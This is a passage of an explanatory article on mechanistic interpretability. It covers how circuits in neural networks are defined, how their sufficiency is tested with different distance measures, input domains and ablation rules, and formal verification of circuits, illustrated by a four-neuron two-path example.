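# Sufficient circuits as explanations of model behaviour: how circuit-finding is defined as a search problem

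## What is a circuit in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, with numerical settings learned from data. Engineers can inspect every setting and still be unable to explain why the network gives a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what goes on inside it. One of its main objects of study is the *circuit*, a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, divide the work into two stages. Researchers first locate a minimal part of the network that drives the behaviour, and then work out what algorithm that part carries out. The first stage, circuit discovery, is a search through the many possible parts of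 a network for one that reproduces the behaviour without help from the rest. Such a circuit is called *sufficient* for the behaviour.

### Networks as graphs

The feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is the easiest kind of neural network to picture. It consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation. A neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. Inputs of 0 and 1 give 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so the activation is 0.

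Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, write the whole calculation as one rule for each layer. With h₀ standing for the input x, layer i computes

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights into that layer and bᵢ holds its biases. The function fᵢ is ReLU in every layer but the last. The last layer has a step function instead, whose value is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so that the network ends in a yes or a no. The trained network as a whole is the model, M, and M(x) is its output on input x.

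One can draw the network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). Each neuron is a node, and each connection from a neuron to one in the next layer is an edge with a weight. The edges run only forward, from input to output, so the graph has no loops.

### Transformers and the choice of unit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for each token that might come next. For each position in the sequence, it keeps and updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this stream as the sum of the numbers that encode the input and the outputs of all the components so far. The components are attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward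 networks that transform the information at each position separately. Much of the research on circuits has used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer.

Because every output stays in the sum, a component in the second layer feeds directly into one in the ninth. Researchers therefore draw an edge from each component to every later one, so the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,000 edges.

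Whoever draws the graph has to decide what counts as one node, which can be a whole head or MLP block, a single neuron, or a head at one particular token position. The field has not settled this, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes. The choice changes how large a circuit looks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%, but they report 1.1% because they count each head at each token position as a separate node.

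The choice of units also determines what a search can find. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) compared methods on the same name-completion task in GPT-2. Three earlier methods, which work mainly on connections between whole heads and blocks, removed none of the MLP blocks and almost none of the neurons inside them. The paper's own method, which can remove blocks, heads and single neurons, removed half of the MLP blocks and 73.6% of the neurons in the first of each block's two layers. Removing a block also removes its neurons, so the remaining blocks must have lost nearly half of their first-layer neurons, which a search over whole blocks could not have found. The smaller circuit still got about 96% of the test sentences right, but its output probabilities were further from the full model's than those of the closest earlier method.

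A single neuron may not be the best choice of node, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single edge between them represents 25 connections. They therefore allow a node to be a *feature*, which they define as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Such a direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. Researchers now often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. It is uncertain whether circuits benefit from using features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*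 (2026) cites evidence that circuits of MLP neurons are just as sparse as circuits of features, but leaves open whether that holds across models.

### Circuits and what they leave out

A circuit C is a subset of the model's components and the connections among them. For a feed-forward network, Adolfi and colleagues take the components to be neurons. One picks some of the neurons, keeps every connection between them, and drops everything else. The input and output neurons are always included, because a circuit without them could not take the same input as the model or give the same kind of output.

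Other researchers define circuits by connections instead of neurons. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a set of edges that lead from the input to the output. This choice can determine whether a circuit appears to work at all. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task of copying a token from earlier in the sequence, and scored them in two ways. The first method kept only the edges that the search had selected. The second kept every edge leading out of a component if the search had selected any of them. The second method is closer to the usual practice, and it raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

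Shi and colleagues explain that a circuit in this sense cannot yet be run, because the components that remain still need inputs from those that were removed. If a neuron adds up three activations and one comes from a neuron outside the circuit, the calculation needs some number in its place. The simplest choice is *zero ablation*, which sets the output of every removed component to 0, though an average or a value from another input can be used instead. In a feed-forward network, zero ablation amounts to erasing each removed neuron and its connections from the graph, because a term of zero adds nothing to a sum.

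Once the replacement values are fixed, the circuit is a function in its own right, so its output can be compared with the model's on the same input. Wang and colleagues write C(x) for the circuit's output on input x and M(x) for the model's.

### The circuit hypothesis

The *circuit hypothesis*, as Shi and colleagues word it, is that language models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks. Without the word "small", the claim would be trivially true, since the whole network is a subnetwork of itself. The hypothesis could be false, because every component might contribute a little to a capability, leaving no small subnetwork that can perform it alone.

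The idea comes from research on vision. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that the features of a neural network and the weights between them form circuits that people can study rigorously, a claim they called speculative. Their examples came from the image classifier InceptionV1. For example, its car detector combines a detector for windows at the top of its field with one for wheels at the bottom. They found such circuits largely by reading the weights. Two years later Wang and colleagues applied the term to a language model, but in a different sense. They defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and their nodes were attention heads, which are coarser units than features. They checked the circuit by switching off all the other heads. Conmy and colleagues then observed that several research groups had followed the same steps: pick a behaviour and a way to measure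 it, pick the units, and remove as many connections as possible by trial. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, their algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

That result is encouraging for the hypothesis, but some circuits from this period have failed strict tests. Shi and colleagues tested six of them against three criteria: the circuit performs on a par with the model, removing the circuit removes the ability, and every edge in the circuit matters. Two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers met all three. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one met two criteria, another met one, and the circuits for completing names and for later years met none. All four were still far from random pieces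 of the network, so the hypothesis looks roughly right for these behaviours, though not exactly right for any of them.

### The two-path example

In a model the size of GPT-2 nobody can check every circuit. A network with four neurons makes that possible. The *two-path example* has one input neuron, whose value x is 0 or 1, two hidden neurons A and B (hidden because they lie between input and output), and one output neuron:

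- A = ReLU(x)
- B = ReLU(x)
- M(x) = 1 if A + B is at least 1, otherwise 0

All four weights are 1. The hidden neurons have a bias of 0 and the output neuron has a bias of −1, so the output is the step function of A + B − 1. The name comes from the two routes from x to the output, one through A and one through B. When x = 0, both hidden neurons are 0 and the output is 0. When x = 1, both are 1, their sum is 2, and the output is 1.

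Every circuit includes the input and output neurons, so only A and B can be included or left out, which gives four possible circuits. With zero ablation, a hidden neuron outside the circuit contributes 0 to the sum for every input. For example, if the circuit contains A but not B, then x = 1 gives A + B = 1 + 0 = 1, which is just enough for an output of 1.

| Hidden neurons in the circuit | A + B for x = 0 | C(0) | A + B for x = 1 | C(1) |
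|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B (the whole model) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two middle rows depend on the step function's value at zero. With one hidden neuron removed, A + B − 1 is exactly zero for x = 1, so the output is 1 only because the step function gives 1 at zero. Adolfi and colleagues use this as their general definition, but an appendix of the same paper has the function give 0 at zero. Under that rule, the output in both rows would be 0 for either input.

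The number of rows depends on the choice of unit. Treating the hidden layer as a single block, as many studies treat the MLP blocks of a transformer, leaves only the first and last rows. Choosing among the four connections instead of the neurons gives 2⁴ = 16 subsets to try.

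## When does a circuit suffice for a behaviour, and over which inputs?

In the two-path example, the circuit that contains only A has the same output as the model for x = 0 and for x = 1, so it is sufficient for the model's behaviour on those two inputs. The general definition has the same form. Let D be the *input domain*, the set of inputs over which the circuit has to match the model. A circuit C, run with everything outside it ablated, is sufficient over D if

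C(x) = M(x) for every x in D.

Adolfi and colleagues use this equation, which suits a network that ends in a yes or a no. A language model's output is a list of about 50,000 token scores, and removing almost any component changes them slightly. Under strict equality, hardly anything short of the whole model would be sufficient. Researchers therefore ask only that the two outputs be close:

d(C(x), M(x)) ≤ δ for every x in D,

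where d measures the distance between two outputs and δ is the tolerance. Most studies of language models relax the condition once more and ask for closeness only on average over a dataset. The full yes-or-no condition is the *faithfulness test*. It fixes the measure, the tolerance, the input domain and the values that stand in for the missing components, and a change to any of these can change which circuits pass.

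### Measures of distance

These scores are called *logits*. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so tokens with higher logits are more likely. Suppose that, after "John gave a drink to", the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

The simplest measure is the exact label, which compares only the top choices. Both are "Mary", so the circuit matches the model. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, or equivalently the log of the ratio of their probabilities. It is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the model and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the circuit, so the circuit keeps less than a fifth of the model's logit difference. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the full probability distributions. With p for the model's probabilities and q for the circuit's,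 it is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens, here 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the circuit gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the model.

A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a second circuit gives "Mary" 0.09, "John" 0.01 and "the" 0.9. The ratio between the names is still nine to one, so the logit difference matches the model's exactly, but the KL divergence is 2.30, ten times that of the first circuit. The top choice is now "the", although it is still "Mary" if only the two names are compared. The terms also vary between studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues reserve "faithfulness" for the KL divergence and "sufficiency" for how often the circuit produces the correct token.

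### Averages and single inputs

In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested their name-completion circuit on sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They computed F, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. For GPT-2 small F was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. They measured faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's average and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's average, so by this measure the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Barez and colleagues define a similar sufficiency score, the circuit's average score divided by the model's.

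Neither version compares the circuit with the model on any single input, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The following logit differences are invented:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Size of the gap | Same name preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | |

Both averages are 2.5, so |F(M) − F(C)| is 0 and the circuit achieves 100% of the model's performance. Yet the circuit differs from the model by at least 2 on every prompt, and on the fourth it prefers the right name where the model prefers the wrong one. The average per-prompt gap (2.5) or the largest (3) would have revealed the mismatch.

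The real circuit behaves similarly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the prompts that GPT-2 small completes correctly from those it gets wrong, and counted how often the circuit picked the same name as the model. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit picked the right name. Picking the right name where the model fails makes the circuit more accurate than GPT-2 small but a worse description of it. The model made only 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, so they hardly affect an average, and the circuit's normalised faithfulness score was 0.956, where 1 is ideal. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though those methods searched for circuits that match the model's whole output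 distribution, not for circuits that give right answers.

Part of the reason may be that errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank on some multiple-choice science questions but persisted for name completion. When they added 63 nodes (attention heads at particular token positions) to the circuit, the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the remaining prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original 26 heads are roughly sufficient for getting the names right, but reproducing the model's mistakes as well requires a larger circuit.

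A still stricter approach looks for the inputs on which the circuit does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the name-completion circuit on a million pairs of inputs, using the second input in each pair to supply values for the components outside the circuit. The circuit's KL divergence from the model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for completing years did better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and its top choice matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

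A bad score on a single input does not always mean the circuit is flawed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined a common score that is computed for each input. It measures how much the output shifts when a clean prompt replaces a corrupted one, and divides the circuit's shift by the model's. If the model's shift is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.6, the ratio is 6, far from the 1 that equal shifts would give, although the gap of 0.5 is smaller than any in the table above. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores mostly come from inputs where the model's shift is small, and they regard this variation as largely benign.

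The order of averaging and dividing matters for the same reason. In the table, the ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the four ratios is 52%. Wu and colleagues' objection applies to scores that divide by the model's own result. KL divergence and a count of matching answers don't divide by it, so the objection doesn't explain the romantic objects or the missing errors.

### Circuits that pass trivially

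The whole model is a sufficient circuit over any domain, which is why researchers also require a circuit to be small.

The empty circuit is the other extreme. In the two-path example, under zero ablation, the circuit with neither A nor B outputs 0 for every input. If the domain contains only x = 0, the model also outputs 0, so a search could return the empty circuit as the smallest sufficient one. Adding x = 1 to the domain rules it out, because the model outputs 1 there. Similarly, if a large image classifier outputs "dog" whenever all its hidden components are off, the empty circuit is sufficient for any set of pictures that the model labels "dog". To avoid this, the domain has to include inputs on which the model's outputs differ.

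A lopsided domain is almost as bad. If 99 out of 100 inputs are x = 0, the empty circuit agrees with the model 99% of the time. The name-completion prompts have a similar weakness, because GPT-2 small picks the right name on 99.1% of them. The rule "always pick the right name" therefore agrees with the model equally often, without using anything from inside it. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 26-head circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, slightly less than this rule. Their normalised score subtracts the empty circuit's average from both the circuit's average and the model's before dividing one by the other. This detects a circuit that does nothing, but not one that picks the right name even when the model doesn't, so they recommend reporting agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

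### From one input to every input

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish *local* sufficiency, where the circuit matches the model on a finite set of known inputs (as few as one), from *global* sufficiency, where it matches the model on every possible input. For language models, Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish circuits for one prompt from circuits for a task, which researchers usually represent with a dataset of examples.

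Local sufficiency is easy to check by running the circuit and the model on each input and comparing their outputs, but the result holds only for the inputs tested. Global sufficiency covers every possible input, and in the two-path example checking it takes just two comparisons. For a language model, though, the possible inputs include computer code, poetry and gibberish, and a circuit that matched the model on all of them would probably have to include most of the model. Global sufficiency is also harder to compute.

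A circuit can also be judged over a distribution, a recipe for generating inputs such as Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. Researchers test the circuit on a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how large the sample has to be. If 1,282 independent inputs are sorted from lowest to highest by the circuit's divergence from the full model, then with at least 95% probability, the value 96% of the way up is an upper bound on the divergence for 95% of the distribution. Covering 99.9% of the distribution with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 inputs, using the value 99.95% of the way up. However large the sample, the bound leaves out a small share of inputs, on which the circuit could do anything.

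Such a guarantee also covers only prompts that the recipe can produce. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary into their prompts, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The 87% figure does not apply to these prompts, because the original templates never produce them.

For images, the natural domain is often a continuous region. Every picture has infinitely many near-copies with slightly different pixel values, and no sample can include them all. A circuit can match the model at every tested point and still differ from it between those points. In the two-path example, suppose x can take any value from 0 to 1. The model's sum A + B is then 2x, so the model outputs 1 when x is at least 0.5. With only A in the circuit, the sum is x, so the circuit outputs 1 only when x is 1. The two agree at x = 0 and x =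 1, but disagree whenever x is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

### Proving sufficiency over a region

A circuit that provably matches the model throughout such a region is what Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call *input-robust*. They start from a few inputs x₁, …, xₖ and a radius ε. The domain D contains every input z that one can reach from some xⱼ by changing each pixel value by at most ε. The circuit is input-robust if

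‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in D,

while the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values. The bars stand for the size of the difference. For classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compare the logit of the correct class in the circuit with the same logit in the model. They too call this a logit difference, but it compares two networks on one answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' measure compares two answers within one network.

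Hadad and colleagues prove the condition with a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the range leads to a forbidden output. The verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the range, and if the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. A verifier normally handles one network, but sufficiency involves two, the circuit and the full model, so they join the two in what they call a siamese encoding. They copy the circuit, set the missing components in the copy to their fixed values, and connect the copy and the full model to the same input layer. The joined network outputs the logits of both, and the forbidden outputs are those in which the two sets of logits differ by more than δ.

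For the two-path circuit that contains only A, the joined network has one input x, three hidden neurons (A and B from the model, and a copy of A) and two outputs, M(x) and C(x). A verifier could prove that the outputs agree for every x from 0 to 0.4, because both are 0. Between 0.9 and 1, it could find a counterexample such as x = 0.95, where M(x) = 1 and C(x) = 0.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small vision networks: classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, in the others. The search started with the whole model and went through the components one by one, removing each if the remaining circuit still passed the test. One version tested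 the circuit only on a batch of three images, while the other required a proof that it passed throughout the region around them. The verifier then checked the circuits from both versions over that region. The table gives averages over at least 100 batches for each network.

| Network | Components in the model | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified circuits: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
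|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% follows from the method, since the search never dropped a component without a proof. More surprisingly, more than half of the sampled circuits failed on nearby inputs, although each had passed on all three of its images. This is probably because a search that keeps removing components while the test still passes tends to stop just inside the tolerance, where a tiny change is enough to cross it. For example, the sum for the circuit that contains only A just reaches the threshold at x = 1. Certified circuits had only about one to three more components on average, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes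 instead of less than a second.

These figures depend heavily on the size of the input region. If the region is wide enough, the search returns nearly the whole model, which is trivially sufficient. As the radius increased from 0.005 to 0.05, the share of sampled MNIST circuits that were robust fell from 46% to zero, and the certified circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the model's 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, the certified circuits at the largest radius contained 7.9 of the 8 filters.

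The choice of measure matters as much, so a circuit's size means little unless the test is named. On MNIST, when the test required only that the winning class keep half its lead over the runner-up, sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and 73% of them were robust. When it required that no logit differ from the full model's by more than 4, they averaged 25.6 neurons and 6% were robust.

A proof of this kind covers every input in its region, which no sample can do, but verification is slow. The largest of these networks has 72 components, while the graph of GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. The proof also assumes that the components outside the circuit take one fixed set of values. Hadad and colleagues separately define patching-robust circuits, which cover a range of such values.

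### Stability when the dataset changes

A different kind of certificate concerns the search itself. Many methods return a different circuit when a researcher replaces a few examples in the dataset with equally good ones. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that works with any search method and guarantees that the circuit will not change when the dataset changes slightly. The procedure makes 1,000 random versions of the dataset by deleting each example with a set probability, and runs the search on each version. The final circuit contains the components that the search selects in more than a chosen share of the runs, after allowing for sampling error.

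The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If p is the deletion probability and τ the required share of runs, r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. For images the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give log 0.55/log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1. With 99.9% confidence, each component that the procedure has ruled in or out keeps that status after any single edit. Raising r to 5 with τ still at 0.95 would require deleting almost nine in ten examples for each run, which is practical only for large datasets.

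This certificate does not establish whether C(x) is close to M(x). A search method that ignored its data and always returned the empty circuit would be perfectly stable. As Anani and colleagues point out, Hadad and colleagues certify how a fixed circuit behaves when its input changes, whereas Anani and colleagues certify which circuit the search returns when the dataset changes. Their method needs no verifier, so it can handle much larger models, including GPT-2 small.

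Anani and colleagues measure sufficiency separately, as average accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their certified circuits labelled 95% of the pictures correctly, compared with 78% for the full model. The paper presents the higher accuracy as an advantage, which it may be for classifying pictures. But the gap means that circuit and model disagree on at least 17% of the pictures, and on those the circuits fail the definition C(x) = M(x). Each circuit also covered a single class and was tested only on pictures of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would have scored 100% on crocodiles, just as the empty circuit in the two-path example is sufficient when the only input is x = 0.

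## What should the rest of the network do while the circuit is tested?

A circuit's output depends on the values that stand in for the missing components as well as on x. Written out in full, the sufficiency condition is

C(x | outside = α) = M(x) for every x in D,

where α stands for those values. The same circuit can meet this condition for one α and fail it for another, so the claim that a circuit is sufficient is incomplete until it comes with α, or with the rule that produces α.

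### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Besides zero ablation, three rules are common. *Mean ablation* sets each outside activation to its average over a reference dataset. *Resample ablation* runs the model on another input, drawn at random, and copies the outside activations from that run. *Patching* from a chosen input works the same way, but the researcher picks the input, usually one that resembles x but has a different correct answer. Many papers call both of the last two rules "patching".

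Zero ablation is usually criticised because zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 2 and 3, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and that alone may make the output wrong. Zeros can also make a set of components look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, compared a circuit of attention heads with other sets of heads. With everything else set to zero, one of these other sets kept the most accuracy on several languages, yet removing it from the model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing may have silenced heads that interfere with the answer, or that the model has redundant heads. Zero ablation does have the advantages that it needs no reference data and that nothing from outside the circuit can help the circuit.

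Mean ablation keeps activations closer to their usual range but removes less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that replacing an activation with its average deletes the information that varies across the reference dataset and preserves whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues tested their name-completion circuit with averages over prompts that used the same templates but three unrelated names. Such averages can still carry the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Mean ablation remains common. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, applies it to everything outside the circuit.

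The average may still be a value the component never takes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats this objection from earlier work, along with the objections that mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably and can delete variation the model needs. The paper uses mean ablation anyway. A stricter test, which requires all the activations that an explanation treats as equivalent to be interchangeable, proved much harder to pass, and the authors consider mean ablation's lower rigour acceptable.

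Resample ablation gives each component outside the circuit a value that it really produces on another input. The combination may still be unnatural, because the circuit responds to one input while the rest of the network holds values from another. Those values also carry information about the other input, which can push the output towards a wrong answer, and the result varies from draw to draw. Patching from a chosen input avoids the random draw, but the result then depends on which input is chosen. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, activation patching made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. One possible reason is that two closely matched prompts produce nearly the same activations in most of the network, so replacing one prompt's activations with the other's removes little information.

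### The two-path example under three rules

The table shows what happens in the two-path example when the hidden neurons outside the circuit are set to zero, their average, or the value they take on the other input. The average is 0.5 if the reference data contain both inputs equally often.

| Hidden neurons in the circuit | Values outside | A + B for x = 0 | C(0) | A + B for x = 1 | C(1) | Matches the model |
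|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | on both inputs |
| A | mean | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | on both inputs |
| A | other input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | only for x = 1 |
| none | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | only for x = 0 |
| none | mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | only for x = 1 |
| none | other input | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on neither |

The circuit containing only hidden neuron A is sufficient under zero and mean ablation. It fails at x = 0 when B takes its value from the other input, because B = 1 is enough to turn the output on. The circuit containing only B behaves the same way, so only the pair is sufficient under this last rule. The pair passes every version of the test because it leaves no hidden neuron to ablate.

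The failure at x = 0 also explains part of the success under zero ablation. A can turn the output on whatever B does, but the output stays off only if A and B are both off. When x = 0, B is already 0 in the model, so zero ablation happens to give it the right value.

Under zero or mean ablation, the empty circuit gives the same output for every input. That output depends on the ablation rule and, for mean ablation, on the reference data. If a share p of the reference inputs are ones, both neurons are set to p and their sum is 2p, so the empty circuit outputs 1 when p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Many scores use the empty circuit as a baseline, so the choice of rule affects both the baseline and the circuit's own result.

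### Signals that do not vary

Zero ablation and resample ablation differ most for components whose activations barely vary between inputs. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew its algorithm exactly. At each position, it outputs the fraction of preceding characters that are the letter x. One connection carries each token's position to an attention head. A circuit can omit this connection under resample ablation, because positions are the same for every text and resampling preserves them, whereas zero ablation removes the position information and so requires the circuit to include the connection.

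Conmy and colleagues had used this transformer to test three search methods. The methods relied on resampling or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the connections that zero ablation requires, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections that resampling requires and made all three methods select connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

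In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports a similar effect in a trained language model. The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for their effect under zero ablation and measured the answer margin, the logit difference between the right and the wrong option. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% or less, so the 27% drop is weaker evidence than it seems that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

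The neurons' activations were almost constant across questions. They typically differed from their average on the other questions by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the answer depends on, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained information about the particular question. Zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions also cut the margin, by 24%.

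Yavuz removed neurons from the full model instead of running a circuit alone, but the result matters for circuits too. A search that zeroes everything outside the circuit would tend to keep these 12 neurons, whereas a search that resamples could probably drop them with little damage. This difference does not hold for all neurons. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, values from other questions could do about as much damage as zeros.

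Both kinds of search are valid. In the name-completion task, some mechanism in GPT-2 small has to determine that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include that mechanism, and mean ablation for those who take it as given and only want to know how the model picks the right name. In their view, defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts.

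### Isolation and context

Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour in isolation, which in their framework means zero ablation. They accept that zero is a somewhat arbitrary value and can misrepresent what a neuron does when the rest of the network is running, but they argue that researchers sometimes want isolation. Someone who plans to prune a network, for example, needs a part that works after the rest is removed.

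This argument supports mean ablation almost as well, at least in a feed-forward network. A neuron fixed at its average contributes a constant amount to each neuron it feeds, whatever the input, so one can add those constants to the next layer's biases and delete the neuron. In the two-path example, fixing B at 0.5 is equivalent to changing the output neuron's bias from −1 to −0.5, so the circuit with only A can run on its own. A resampled circuit cannot, because it needs fresh values from a run of the full model.

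For circuits in context, Adolfi and colleagues define a separate problem, Bounded Local Circuit Patching:

- **Input:** a feed-forward network M, a whole number k, an input y and a set of inputs X.
- **Output:** a set C of at most k neurons such that, for every x in X, the network outputs M(y) when the neurons in C have their activations from y and the other neurons have theirs from x. If no such set exists, the output says so.

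"Bounded" refers to the limit k, and "local" to the known set X. A circuit tested in isolation has to preserve the model's output while the rest of the network is inactive, whereas here it has to change the output from M(x) to M(y) while the rest of the network still responds to x. Adolfi and colleagues therefore connect these circuits with steering and editing a model.

In the two-path example, let y = 1 and let X contain only 0. Patching A alone gives A + B = 1 + 0 = 1, so the output is M(1) = 1 and k = 1 is enough. Now let y = 0 and let X contain only 1. Patching A alone gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the output stays at 1 rather than M(0) = 0. Switching the output off requires patching both neurons, so the problem has no solution with k = 1.

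In deeper networks, the effect of a patch also depends on whether the neurons downstream of it recalculate. Taken literally, the definition holds every neuron outside C at its value for x. In their proofs, however, Adolfi and colleagues let downstream neurons recalculate their activations from the patched ones. Suppose a network is a single chain, in which the input feeds neuron E, E feeds neuron L, and L feeds the output, and suppose C contains only E. Patching E changes the output if L recalculates, but not if L stays at its old value.

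Miller and colleagues describe the same difference in experiments on transformers. An experimenter can run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, or run it on the clean prompt and overwrite everything outside the circuit with corrupted values. Restoring lets the clean signal leave the circuit and reach the output through other components. Overwriting the connections outside the circuit blocks those routes, so it better tests whether the circuit is sufficient.

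### Proof over a range of outside values

Each of these rules tests the circuit with particular outside values, and slightly different ones might give another result. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *patching-robust* if it stays within the tolerance for every set of outside values that the model produces somewhere in a region Z of inputs:

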